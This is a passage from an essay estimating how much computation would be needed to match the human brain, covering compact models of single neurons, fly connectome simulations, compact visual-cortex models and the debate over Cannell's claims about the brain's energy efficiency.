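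Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons is also too pessimistic, because most of them are the cerebellum's tiny granule cells. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each needed the smallest Branch-ELM, the total would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, just below the top of Carlsmith's range. If each needed the seven-layer network, the total would be 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

These results can support almost any reduction factor R, depending on the starting point. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that the detailed simulation of the rat cell needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per millisecond. The smallest Branch-ELM needs about 10⁴, so R is around a million for someone who thought a copy had to include every ion channel. R is well below 1 for someone who started from point neurons, because the better substitute needs more compute. A forecaster can't combine the low S of a point neuron with the large R of the detailed simulation.

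Spieler and colleagues also varied the design to see which parts it needed. Good predictions required 10 to 20 fading memory values, far more than most simple neuron models have, and some of them had to last at least 25 milliseconds. Removing the hidden layer made predictions significantly worse, so the cell combines its branches nonlinearly. Within a branch, simple addition was enough. The branches help only if the model groups neighbouring inputs together, and predictions got worse when the researchers scrambled the input order. A substitute for this cell can therefore omit the individual ion channels and most of the anatomy, but it needs a short memory, a nonlinear way of combining branches, and a rough map of where the synapses are.

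### Are human neurons more demanding?

Estimates based on the rat cell may be too low for people. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, the dendrites of a pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) review the possible effects of this extra length in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. In simulations, a human cell can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (local spikes that depend on NMDA receptors) at once, while the equivalent rat cell can produce 14. Artificial networks of various depths also predict the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

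If the computation grows in proportion to the number of independent branches, a human cell with 25 instead of 14 would need about 1.8 times as much. If it grows with the square of that number, the factor is still only about three. Both factors are small compared with the gap between a point neuron and a Branch-ELM, though a lower prediction score doesn't directly measure how many more operations a good substitute would need.

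Shapira and colleagues describe some human dendrites in which a branch fires if either of two groups of inputs is active, but not if both are. A single point neuron can't perform this operation, called XOR, which is a reason to include branches in a substitute. It doesn't imply that branches need much computation, because a programmer can write XOR in a few operations.

Dendrites also help to determine which cells connect. *Of mice and men*, a 2025 study, reconstructed layers 2 and 3 of mouse and human cortex by computer and found more complex networks in humans, even though human pyramidal cells are much more sparsely packed. The study attributes this to the shape of human dendrites, which are denser around the cell body. A designer who already has the wiring diagram doesn't need to reproduce that shape for this purpose, because the diagram already includes the resulting connections.

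### Timing, chemistry, glia and learning

Neuroscientists disagree about whether exact **spike timing** usually matters or only the number of spikes over some interval. Timing clearly matters in some circuits. Barn owls, for example, use very precisely timed spikes to locate sounds. But in one large brain simulation, changing a single spike reorganised the whole pattern of activity within half a second. Real brains tolerate a good deal of such noise, so they probably don't depend on exact timing everywhere. Carlsmith guesses that spike rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

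The precision of timing greatly affects how much computation a substitute needs. A substitute that applies a one-FLOP threshold every 10 milliseconds needs 10¹³ FLOP/s for the firing decisions of the whole brain. Izhikevich's simple spiking model, updated every millisecond, needs about 10¹⁵. A designer could avoid most of that hundredfold increase by using precise timing only in the circuits that need it, if they can identify those circuits.

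**Neuromodulators** are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and they affect alertness, among much else. A substitute almost certainly needs something that does their job, but this should take little compute, because the signals are mostly slow and reach many cells at once. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type of slow messenger. A program that tracked ten chemical levels separately for each of 10¹¹ neurons, and used ten FLOP to update each level ten times a second, would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, and one set of levels could probably serve thousands of cells, which would reduce it further. Most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so nobody has tested how simple a version would be enough.

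**Glial cells.** The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, and some do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working, then trigger a change in behaviour. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, including them would roughly double the total. The true figure is probably lower, because a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, and many astrocyte signals take seconds. But a single human astrocyte may influence two million synapses, so this is uncertain. An AI probably needs some way to notice that its approach is failing, but it doesn't need a separate class of cells for that.

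**Local plasticity.** Synapses strengthen or weaken according to what happens near them, and a machine that must learn new tasks as people do needs some equivalent. The simplest rules depend on the activity of the two cells a synapse connects and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. More elaborate rules, in which each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation needed to run the network by 2 to 30. Carlsmith thinks learning fits within the 1 to 100 FLOP he already allows for each spike that reaches a synapse. The total would be much larger if every synapse needed an update every millisecond, since even one FLOP per update comes to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

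Dendrites may also exist partly to help the brain learn. Engineers train artificial networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes how the brain could do this as a key open question. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) presents model neurons that receive sensory information in one compartment and feedback from higher areas in another. This separation allowed the network's layers to coordinate their changes, and the network learned to classify images better than one with a single layer. If real dendrites serve this purpose, a computer doesn't need them for it, because it can run backpropagation directly. A substitute could then have simpler cells than the brain, at least for tasks it has already learned.

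### Predicting a cell and doing its job

Most of this evidence concerns predicting a neuron's output, which, as with the retina, can take far more computation than performing the neuron's function. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though it takes a supercomputer to predict one.

He also gives an example of a neuron whose job seems fairly clear, a large cell in the locust's visual system that helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, through complicated electrical processes. Predicting every voltage in the cell would require modeling those processes, but a programmer who only wanted to avoid collisions could just write the formula.

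In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. This is the same type of cell that had needed a seven-layer network to imitate. The model did about as well as a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold. On this task, adding up about 1,000 inputs could replace all the machinery in the cell. But the task was designed for perceptrons, so it can't show whether the cell has abilities that perceptrons lack. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real pyramidal cell a harder task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computation. Christiano was very sceptical that it would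 work.

Good predictions don't guarantee a good substitute, either. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can copy the writer's style but will probably invent an answer when asked about a memory the diary doesn't mention. The Branch-ELM is a simulation in this sense. It learned from random inputs, but some dendritic effects are strongest when inputs arrive in tight clusters, so it might score lower on the patterns a cell receives in a working brain.

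The decisive test would be to replace the neuron with the substitute and see whether the circuit still performs its function. For most of the brain, nobody could yet interpret the result, because nobody knows what that function is.

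## Can the compact design be found by studying the brain?

Bostrom hoped that engineers would replace blocks of a thousand neurons with efficient modules. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 16 million such blocks, which is too many to redesign one at a time if each works differently. But one good design might replace nearly all of them if they are versions of the same circuit.

### How many designs are there to find?

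Bostrom argues that the human neocortex starts out as a flexible, general-purpose mechanism, and that specialised areas form later through experience. His best evidence comes from cortex that has taken on an unusual function. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and cells there became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that brief magnetic pulses over this area caused reading errors, which showed that it contributes to the reading.

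The anatomy is consistent with this. The cortex has similar layers, cells and connections between layers across its different areas and across species. Bostrom adds that humans became more intelligent than other apes over a relatively short period, which left little time for specific knowledge to evolve in the new tissue. A change in a few basic parameters may have been enough to produce the difference.

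If he is right, the reverse-engineering job is fairly small. Researchers need to find the learning rules (he guesses there may be as few as two or three) and the cortex's starting structure, and the rest is learned from experience. In 1997 he made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, around 2012. In 2025 neuroscientists were still unsure which biological details matter.

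Bostrom also says the job would be very hard if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn design. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador defends the milder view that much of an animal's ability comes from wiring that its genes specify. His evidence is that many animals do difficult things soon after birth, before they have had time to learn them. Foals, for example, walk within hours.

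The rewiring experiments don't rule this out. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in signals from a sheet of receptor cells, so a circuit that suits one may suit the other and still be useless for grammar or planning. The rewired ferrets also had a less orderly map of visual features than a normal visual cortex has. Similar anatomy is weak evidence, since two memory chips look the same under a microscope whatever programs they hold. Bostrom also accepts that no other part of the brain can take over from some of its older parts. People who lose the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex's outer surface, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events.

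There is a limit to how hard inborn structure can be to work out, because the genome is far too small to specify each connection separately. Inborn structure must consist mostly of rules that each set up many connections. There could still be hundreds of these rules, with different ones for different regions, and researchers would have to work out each region separately.

### Models built from the fruit fly's wiring

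The fruit fly is the best test of how much a modeller can learn from a wiring diagram, because researchers have mapped almost all of its neurons and synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the map of the central brain into a simulation of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of cells, and a separate prediction of each cell's neurotransmitter determined whether the cell excited or inhibited its targets. All cells had the same electrical properties, taken from earlier work. The only adjustable number was the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

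The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis if activated, and tested each type in living flies by activating it with light. Ten of the 11 types predicted to cause extension did so, as did 4 of the 95 predicted not to.

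That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The study's other predictions are more informative, and 84 per cent of them were correct. With the screen included, the figure is 91 per cent of 164 predictions. Many of the failures have an obvious cause, which is that the model's neurons are silent at rest. Switching on an inhibitory cell therefore does nothing in the model, whereas in a real fly it may quieten a cell that was already firing. The model also has no neuromodulators.

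This is good evidence that very simple neurons can reproduce the broad outline of a reflex, but not that R is large, because the model keeps every neuron and synapse. It does show that a single behaviour uses little of the brain, since even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 of the 127,400 model neurons fire. Silencing single neurons did the most damage when the signal was weak, which Shiu and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit is more redundant when the signal is strong.

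Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added a second source of information, the task the circuit performs. Their model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from the connectome. They didn't know how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or how strong its synapses are, so they found values by training the model to estimate motion in video clips. They trained it without recordings of neural activity, then compared it with 26 published studies that included such recordings.

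Together, the trained models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to increases or decreases in light, and they identified the fly's known motion detectors. Because cells of the same type share values, the model has only 734 adjustable numbers, about one for every 2,000 connections.

That factor measures how much the researchers had to find out, not how much the computer has to do, so it isn't R. The model still processes all 1.5 million connections at every time step. A repetitive circuit can have a very short description and still need as much arithmetic as an irregular one. Bostrom's argument about the cortex is limited for the same reason. A uniform cortex would be easier to understand, but it wouldn't necessarily take less computation to run.

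Lappalainen and colleagues also tried grouping the cells into fewer types. Treating the four subtypes of one motion detector as a single type did not make the predictions worse. Reducing all the cells to three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as bad as those of a model with random values. A designer can apparently ignore some differences between cells, but has to find out which ones.

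### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The fly vision team trained 50 copies of its model with the same wiring on the same task, and they didn't all end up working the same way. One type of motion detector responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the trained models, which had an average error of 5.297 on the motion task, but it responded to downward motion in others, whose average error was 5.316, less than half a per cent higher.

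Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found the classic example of this problem in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). They used a model with three kinds of cell to study a rhythm that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They simulated about 20 million versions of the model with different synapse strengths and mixtures of ion channels. Around 450,000 of them, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range they had recorded from lobsters. Some of these versions differed widely in their synapses and ion channels. So even a perfect recording of the rhythm would leave hundreds of thousands of candidate circuits.

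In later models of mammalian circuits, too, different connections can produce similar results. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) describes 47 model networks of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal system, that all make similar inputs easier to tell apart. Their synapse strengths vary widely, and in one network a whole class of cells never fires. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026), researchers removed a rule that kept the model's synapse strengths realistic. The model still matched recorded firing rates almost as well, but the pattern of connections between similar cells changed.

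Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out when neural recordings can supply what a wiring diagram leaves out. They built a "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" with the same wiring but unknown cell properties. Training the student on the teacher's task was often not enough to make its activity match the teacher's. Training it to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons could be enough, and the student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons in the network.

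That is encouraging for circuits whose activity follows a few patterns, such as the one behind the fly's sense of direction, which was one of their test cases. Whether it is encouraging for the cortex depends on how many dimensions cortical activity has, which is still disputed. If the number of dimensions keeps growing with the number of neurons, as Manley and colleagues found, the number of recordings has to grow as well.

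A model may succeed for the wrong reason. Shiu and colleagues checked theirs by shuffling the connection strengths, and the sugar signal then reached the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in this kind of test. Researchers often adjust the unmeasured properties of cells until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring, which puts the shuffled wiring at a disadvantage.

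Liu shows how much this can matter in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. When each wiring could use its own best values, one part of the real wiring was more accurate than a shuffled version by 0.09. When Liu allowed only values that fit brain-imaging data, the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all, so something important is missing from the model. Other claims held in every version of the test, including the claim that the fly's compass circuit needs its ring-shaped wiring to hold a steady heading.

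A designer who wants a working stomach rhythm doesn't need the animal's exact values, since any of the 450,000 working versions will do. But all of these versions have the same number of cells and synapses, so they need about the same amount of computation. To find a smaller circuit, researchers have to remove parts.

### Cutting a fly circuit down to size

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) removed neurons from a simulated circuit to find a smaller one that still worked. They simulated 4,604 neurons that control the fly's front legs, most of them in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A steady signal from one "command" neuron made the model's leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. The researchers then silenced cells one by one, leaving a cell out if the rhythm continued and putting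 it back if the rhythm stopped.

They repeated this 1,024 times, with randomly chosen cell properties. In 62 per cent of the runs, pruning left the same three neurons between the command neuron and the motor neurons, two that excite and one that inhibits. The original model had 3,142 neurons in that position, about 1,000 times as many.

The match with Bostrom's number is a coincidence, and most of the removed cells weren't redundant in any useful sense. The three remaining cells produce a rhythm in response to one command, but the fly also has to steer, groom, climb, and keep its legs in step. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original rhythm speeds up when the command gets stronger, and that the small circuit loses this feature. Removing the other 3,139 cells mostly removes functions, which helps only if the finished machine doesn't need them.

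Mahdavi and colleagues examined the same model more systematically. With the command neuron and all 144 leg motor neurons included, the small circuit has 148 cells. It worked in all 32 of their test simulations, and removing any of the three central neurons stopped it from working. But changing the task changed which cells were needed. The smallest circuits they found for two tasks had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the cells they had decided in advance to keep, the two circuits used 11 neurons between them and shared only 3.

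If every behaviour needs a handful of cells that few other behaviours use, a few hundred behaviours would account for all 3,142 cells. Two tasks are far too few to establish that, but they show why nobody can prune a circuit for one task and apply the same reduction to the whole. The result also depends on how much error the researchers tolerate, since several alternative circuits passed under a looser standard.

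Experiments with living flies partly support the simulation. When Pugliese and colleagues used light to activate the command neuron in headless flies, the flies walked, and they took faster steps when the light was brighter. *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that a second team, which traced connections instead of pruning a simulation, arrived at five neurons, only one of which is among the first team's three. The results differ even though walking is one of the fly's simplest behaviours and its wiring diagram is nearly complete, and neither team knows exactly why. Salil Bidaye, who worked on the second study, points out that the simulated circuit shows no coordination between left and right legs.

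### Compact models of the visual cortex

No one has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, so researchers who model the cortex mostly start from recordings. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice as they watched videos. With a small amount of data from another mouse, the network could predict that animal's responses too. It also predicted responses well for kinds of moving pattern that were not in its training data. This suggests the visual cortex does much the same thing in different mice, which helps anyone trying to redesign it. But the network predicts the neurons' activity without copying their wiring, and the researchers weren't trying to make it small.

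*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared how well image-processing networks of different depths predict the activity of mouse neurons. Networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, did at least as well as networks with more than a hundred layers. A good model of the mouse's visual cortex may therefore not need many layers. It could still need a lot of arithmetic if those layers are wide, so the result is only a hint about how much computation is required.

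Benjamin Cowley and colleagues tried to find the smallest adequate model directly, in *Compact Deep Neural Network Models of the Visual Cortex* (2026). They studied V4, an area partway along the visual pathway of macaque monkeys. Its cells respond to colours, textures and curves. The team trained a large model to predict how V4 neurons respond to pictures, then looked for small models that made the same predictions. Cowley said the aim was to compress "big clunky models" into a much smaller form (*Scientists make a pocket sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, The Public's Radio).

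The large model had 60 million parameters, according to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*. An earlier preprint of the study reported that the compact models were equally accurate with 5,000 times fewer parameters, which works out to about 12,000 each. The researchers could then examine a model's parts and see, for example, how it picks out small dots. They also used the models to design pictures that should strongly excite particular neurons, and confirmed the predictions in the monkeys.

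The baseline for the factor of 5,000 was another model, not the tissue. As with the seven-layer network that imitated one rat neuron, the starting point may simply have been much bigger than necessary. The factor also shrinks when the comparison covers many neurons. The large model predicts all of the recorded cells at once, whereas each compact model predicts one. A hundred separate compact models would have 1.2 million parameters, which is 50 times fewer than the large model. A thousand would have 12 million, only 5 times fewer. (Sharing parts between them would help, since the compact models turned out to have similar filters in their early layers.)

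A compact model is harder to compare with brain tissue. Its 12,000 parameters are a little more than twice the 5,000 synapses that Bostrom gives a neuron, but they replace all the processing from the retina through the earlier visual areas to that V4 cell, and V4 cells share most of that machinery. The model also performs more operations than it has parameters, because a convolutional filter uses the same few numbers at every position in the image. And the models only predict responses to pictures, while real V4 neurons may have other functions. The study is good evidence that researchers can find a small, understandable description of what a cortical neuron responds to, but it doesn't provide a value of R for the cortex.

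### Could the methods find a design if it were there?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how the cortex works, so it is hard to tell whether neuroscientists' methods give correct results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested those methods on a system that people already understand completely. They took the transistor-level simulation of the 6502 chip, which runs much slower than the original, and studied it as if it were a brain. The chip's "behaviours" were three early video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

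The researchers knew every connection and could record every transistor at every moment, advantages that no neuroscientist has. They then applied the usual methods of neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time, looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, measured how activity in one region predicted activity in another, and searched for the main patterns in the whole recording.

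Each method produced the kind of results that neuroscientists publish. Some transistors were essential for just one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they weren't specialised for that game. They carry out basic steps like moving or adding numbers, and one game happened to depend on a step that the others didn't need. The analysis did pick up a few real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but it didn't uncover how engineers organised the chip, from simple logic gates up to a processor that follows instructions.

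Removing a transistor made no difference to any of the three games in nearly half of the cases. Many of those transistors do things that the games didn't require, so this result doesn't show that half of the chip is redundant, and the same problem arises with the fly's nerve cord.

The chip isn't a perfect stand-in for a brain. Losing a single transistor often stops the chip, while brains usually tolerate losing a cell. Removing parts one at a time may therefore be more informative in a brain, or less informative where other cells compensate for the missing one. Brains also learn, and a researcher may be able to explain a learned circuit by its goal and its learning rule without tracing every part. The fly vision team did roughly this when it trained its model to detect motion. But Jonas and Kording's result still counts against the hope that better recordings and maps will be enough to reveal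 an efficient design. Redesigning a circuit requires a correct idea of what it computes, and these methods didn't produce one even for a chip with about 3,500 transistors.

### The problem of order

Even if the design can be found, it might come too late to reduce the hardware needed for the first human-level AI, as Bostrom recognised. A thousand-neuron module is useful only if it does what the original neurons did for the rest of the brain. If engineers can test this only in a complete working model of the brain, they must first build that model without the modules, which would take the full 10¹⁷ operations per second. Later copies could use the modules and would need much less computation.

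Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. On these figures, the order of discovery alone would shift the hardware date by 11 to 16 years. But he supposed that anyone who could simulate a brain neuron by neuron would have found at least some savings along the way, which would make the shift smaller.

Engineers can test single circuits alone, and have long done so. Comparing Moravec's edge detector with a retina, for example, did not require a whole brain. The fly studies are further examples, and the headless fly that walks is an especially clear one. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) gives a more general reason for optimism. In its mathematical model of the fly brain, small and nearly independent groups of neurons account for most of the activity, and stimulating one group has little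 effect on the others. The researchers caution that experiments still have to show how well signals spread across the real brain.

Theodore Berger and colleagues (2011) tested a substitute for one part of the hippocampus in a living rat. They recorded the signals entering that part, used a mathematical model to calculate what its output should be, and delivered that output through electrodes. When a drug disrupted the circuit, the stimulation restored much of the rat's performance on a memory task. But the rat only had to remember which of two levers it had pressed, so a substitute could pass that test while missing nearly everything else the hippocampus does.

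Most of these examples come from the edges of the nervous system because inputs and outputs are easier to identify there. A feeding circuit has taste cells at one end and a motor neuron at the other, so experimenters know what goes in and can check whether the output is right. A block of cortex mostly exchanges signals with other blocks of cortex, so someone testing it alone has to supply realistic signals from the rest of the brain and decide which features of its output matter. Even in the fly, the parts are not fully separate. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes local loops that link each part of the body to its own muscles, and long-range circuits that connect these loops.

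Studying small animals would avoid some of these difficulties. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which biological details matter before anyone attempts a mammal. Researchers could test a module in a whole-brain model of a fly, which needs far less than human-level hardware. A fly's brain is also far cheaper to map than a mammal's. Zanichelli and colleagues give a cost of roughly $100 per neuron for recent zebrafish work, and at that rate a wiring diagram would cost about $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human. But flies have no cortex, and the modules that Bostrom had in mind are cortical.

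Testing circuits separately also has to cover nearly all of the brain before it saves very much. Suppose that modules replace a fraction f of the brain's computation and do it with a thousandth of the operations, while the rest remains a direct copy. Then

R = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/1,000].

| Share of the computation replaced | R |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

Perfect modules for half of the brain would bring the hardware date forward by only one doubling time. The dispute about the cortex affects the forecast most through how quickly modules could cover the rest. If the cortex repeats one basic circuit, a module that works in one well-studied area might need only small changes to work in the others, and R could rise from about 1 to a large value within a few years. If each region has its own design, R would rise slowly as researchers worked out each region,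 and it would stay below 10 until they had replaced about nine tenths of the computation.

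## Is the brain already close to the best possible design?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, doubts that the brain leaves much room for a more compact design. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that a conventional learning machine running on 10 watts, with the brain's limited ability to shed heat, could hardly do better.

He makes two claims that bear on R. The first is that the energy the brain uses per operation is within roughly a factor of ten of the least that physics allows. The second is that, for the jobs the brain evolved to do, such as vision, its circuits use about as few operations as possible. The energy claim alone does not constrain R, because a pool of cells that averages out noise could use the least possible energy per operation and still be replaceable by a single number.

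### Landauer's limit

A computer erases a bit when it sets it to a known value regardless of what was there before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this always releases a minimum amount of heat:

kT ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion at that temperature. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV).

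Carlsmith uses this to put a ceiling on the brain's computation, an approach he calls the limit method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because physics allows some kinds of computation that erase almost nothing.

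The ceiling is also seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that this kind of bound is a bit like using the population of the world to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found it a useful answer to people who think the brain's computation is unknown, or that matching it would take a very detailed biophysical simulation.

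### Cannell's estimates for wires and synapses

Cannell thinks the practical limit is much closer to what the brain actually uses. A switch that runs on only 0.02 eV gives the wrong result almost half the time. By his figures, 0.1 eV brings the error rate down to about 1 in 100, and 1 eV makes errors extremely rare. He also charges for communication. He treats a wire or a nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile has to spend the energy of a reliable bit to pass the signal on. His figures imply about 10⁹ metres of wiring in the brain, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying an average of 10 bits per second:

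10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

Cannell assumes that each synapse works like an analog multiplier. It multiplies the incoming signal by its weight, and the number of ions that flow represents the answer. A count of N particles fluctuates by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses 100,000, at up to 0.1 eV each. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, which would take at least 0.1 to 1 watt. When a typical synapse is active, about as many ions cross its membrane as he predicts.

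Wires and synapses together would then need up to 2 watts, compared with the 10 that Cannell allows for the brain. This estimate depends heavily on his choice of 8 bits, which he bases partly on the 5 to 8 bits of precision that artificial networks need while they learn. Direct measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest about 5 bits. At 5 bits, a synapse needs only about 1,000 particles, and its minimum energy falls by a factor of 64.

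Cannell uses heat to explain why the brain is neither smaller nor faster. The brain gives off about ten watts through its surface, which is roughly the intensity of sunlight on the ground. A brain with a tenth of the radius giving off the same heat would have to shed a hundred times as much per unit of surface area. Running at a million cycles per second instead of a thousand would take 10 kilowatts. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a machine can pump its heat to a radiator of any size, so the cooling limit applies to animals much more than to data centres.

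### What this would mean for chips

If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers can expect roughly another millionfold improvement after their chips match it. Cannell estimates that this would take about two decades. If the brain is already near the limit, chips will match it only when they have little room left to improve, so human-level AI will arrive near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors.

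He thinks the graphics chips of 2021 were already within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits. He cites a model by Ralph Cavin and colleagues in which the last conventional chips hold 100 times as many transistors but are only about three times as energy-efficient. Running all those transistors at full speed would take an unrealistic 10 kilowatts.

But this argument is mostly about how far AI could go beyond human level, because a data centre doesn't have to run on 10 watts. Cannell wrote that if anyone knew the brain's remaining secrets, 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about $1 million. Each running copy would use about 1 kilowatt, a hundred times as much as a brain, and he estimates that power and cooling would cost $2,000 a year. In the later discussion, he agreed that energy probably wouldn't be a tight constraint on early human-level systems. One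 commenter drew a comparison with flight, where birds travel a long way on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap and planes are much faster.

### Does the brain have to spend that energy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has said that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell disputed this claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

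Carlsmith's figures seem to support Yudkowsky more. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. If it reaches about 1,000 synapses, and each does the equivalent of 1 to 100 FLOP, each FLOP uses between 10⁵ and 10⁸ kT. Landauer's limit for erasing a bit is 0.7 kT.

Cannell's estimate differs so much mainly because it counts the energy needed to send signals along the brain's wiring. His figure of 10⁹ metres of wiring, divided among 10¹¹ neurons, gives each neuron a centimetre, or 10⁷ nanometres. At 1 eV (about 40 kT) per nanometre, sending one bit along all of it takes 4 × 10⁸ kT. If a neuron fires once a second and each spike conveys 10 bits, the minimum is 4 × 10⁹ kT per spike, and the brain uses 2.5 to 25 times that much. Without the energy requirement per nanometre, most of that minimum disappears.

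His critics say that physics requires no such energy use. Moving a signal along an axon computes nothing, since the same bit comes out that went in. The pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliability doesn't have to use up much energy either, because a machine can represent a bit with a lot of energy and recover nearly all of it afterwards. DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 eV (16 bits at 0.02 eV each), compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version.

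Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which, like brains, throw away the energy of every bit. Almost nobody is working on machines that recover that energy, and such machines may never be practical. But he agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted give each side some support. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy because the brain uses so much of it. He also reports that statistical physicists regard reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, as a non-starter. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentions in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate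 about 5 bits.

### The prize contest

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't judge it himself, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The contest attracted more than 100 comments. The most direct test came from a contributor called spxtr, who worked out what happens in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal goes in, the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat, and enough gets through to carry up to 160 billion bits per second:

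0.9 watts / (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's minimum was 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³, and the figure for an ordinary cable is more than 100 times lower. The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, but a limit set by basic physics would apply to it too.

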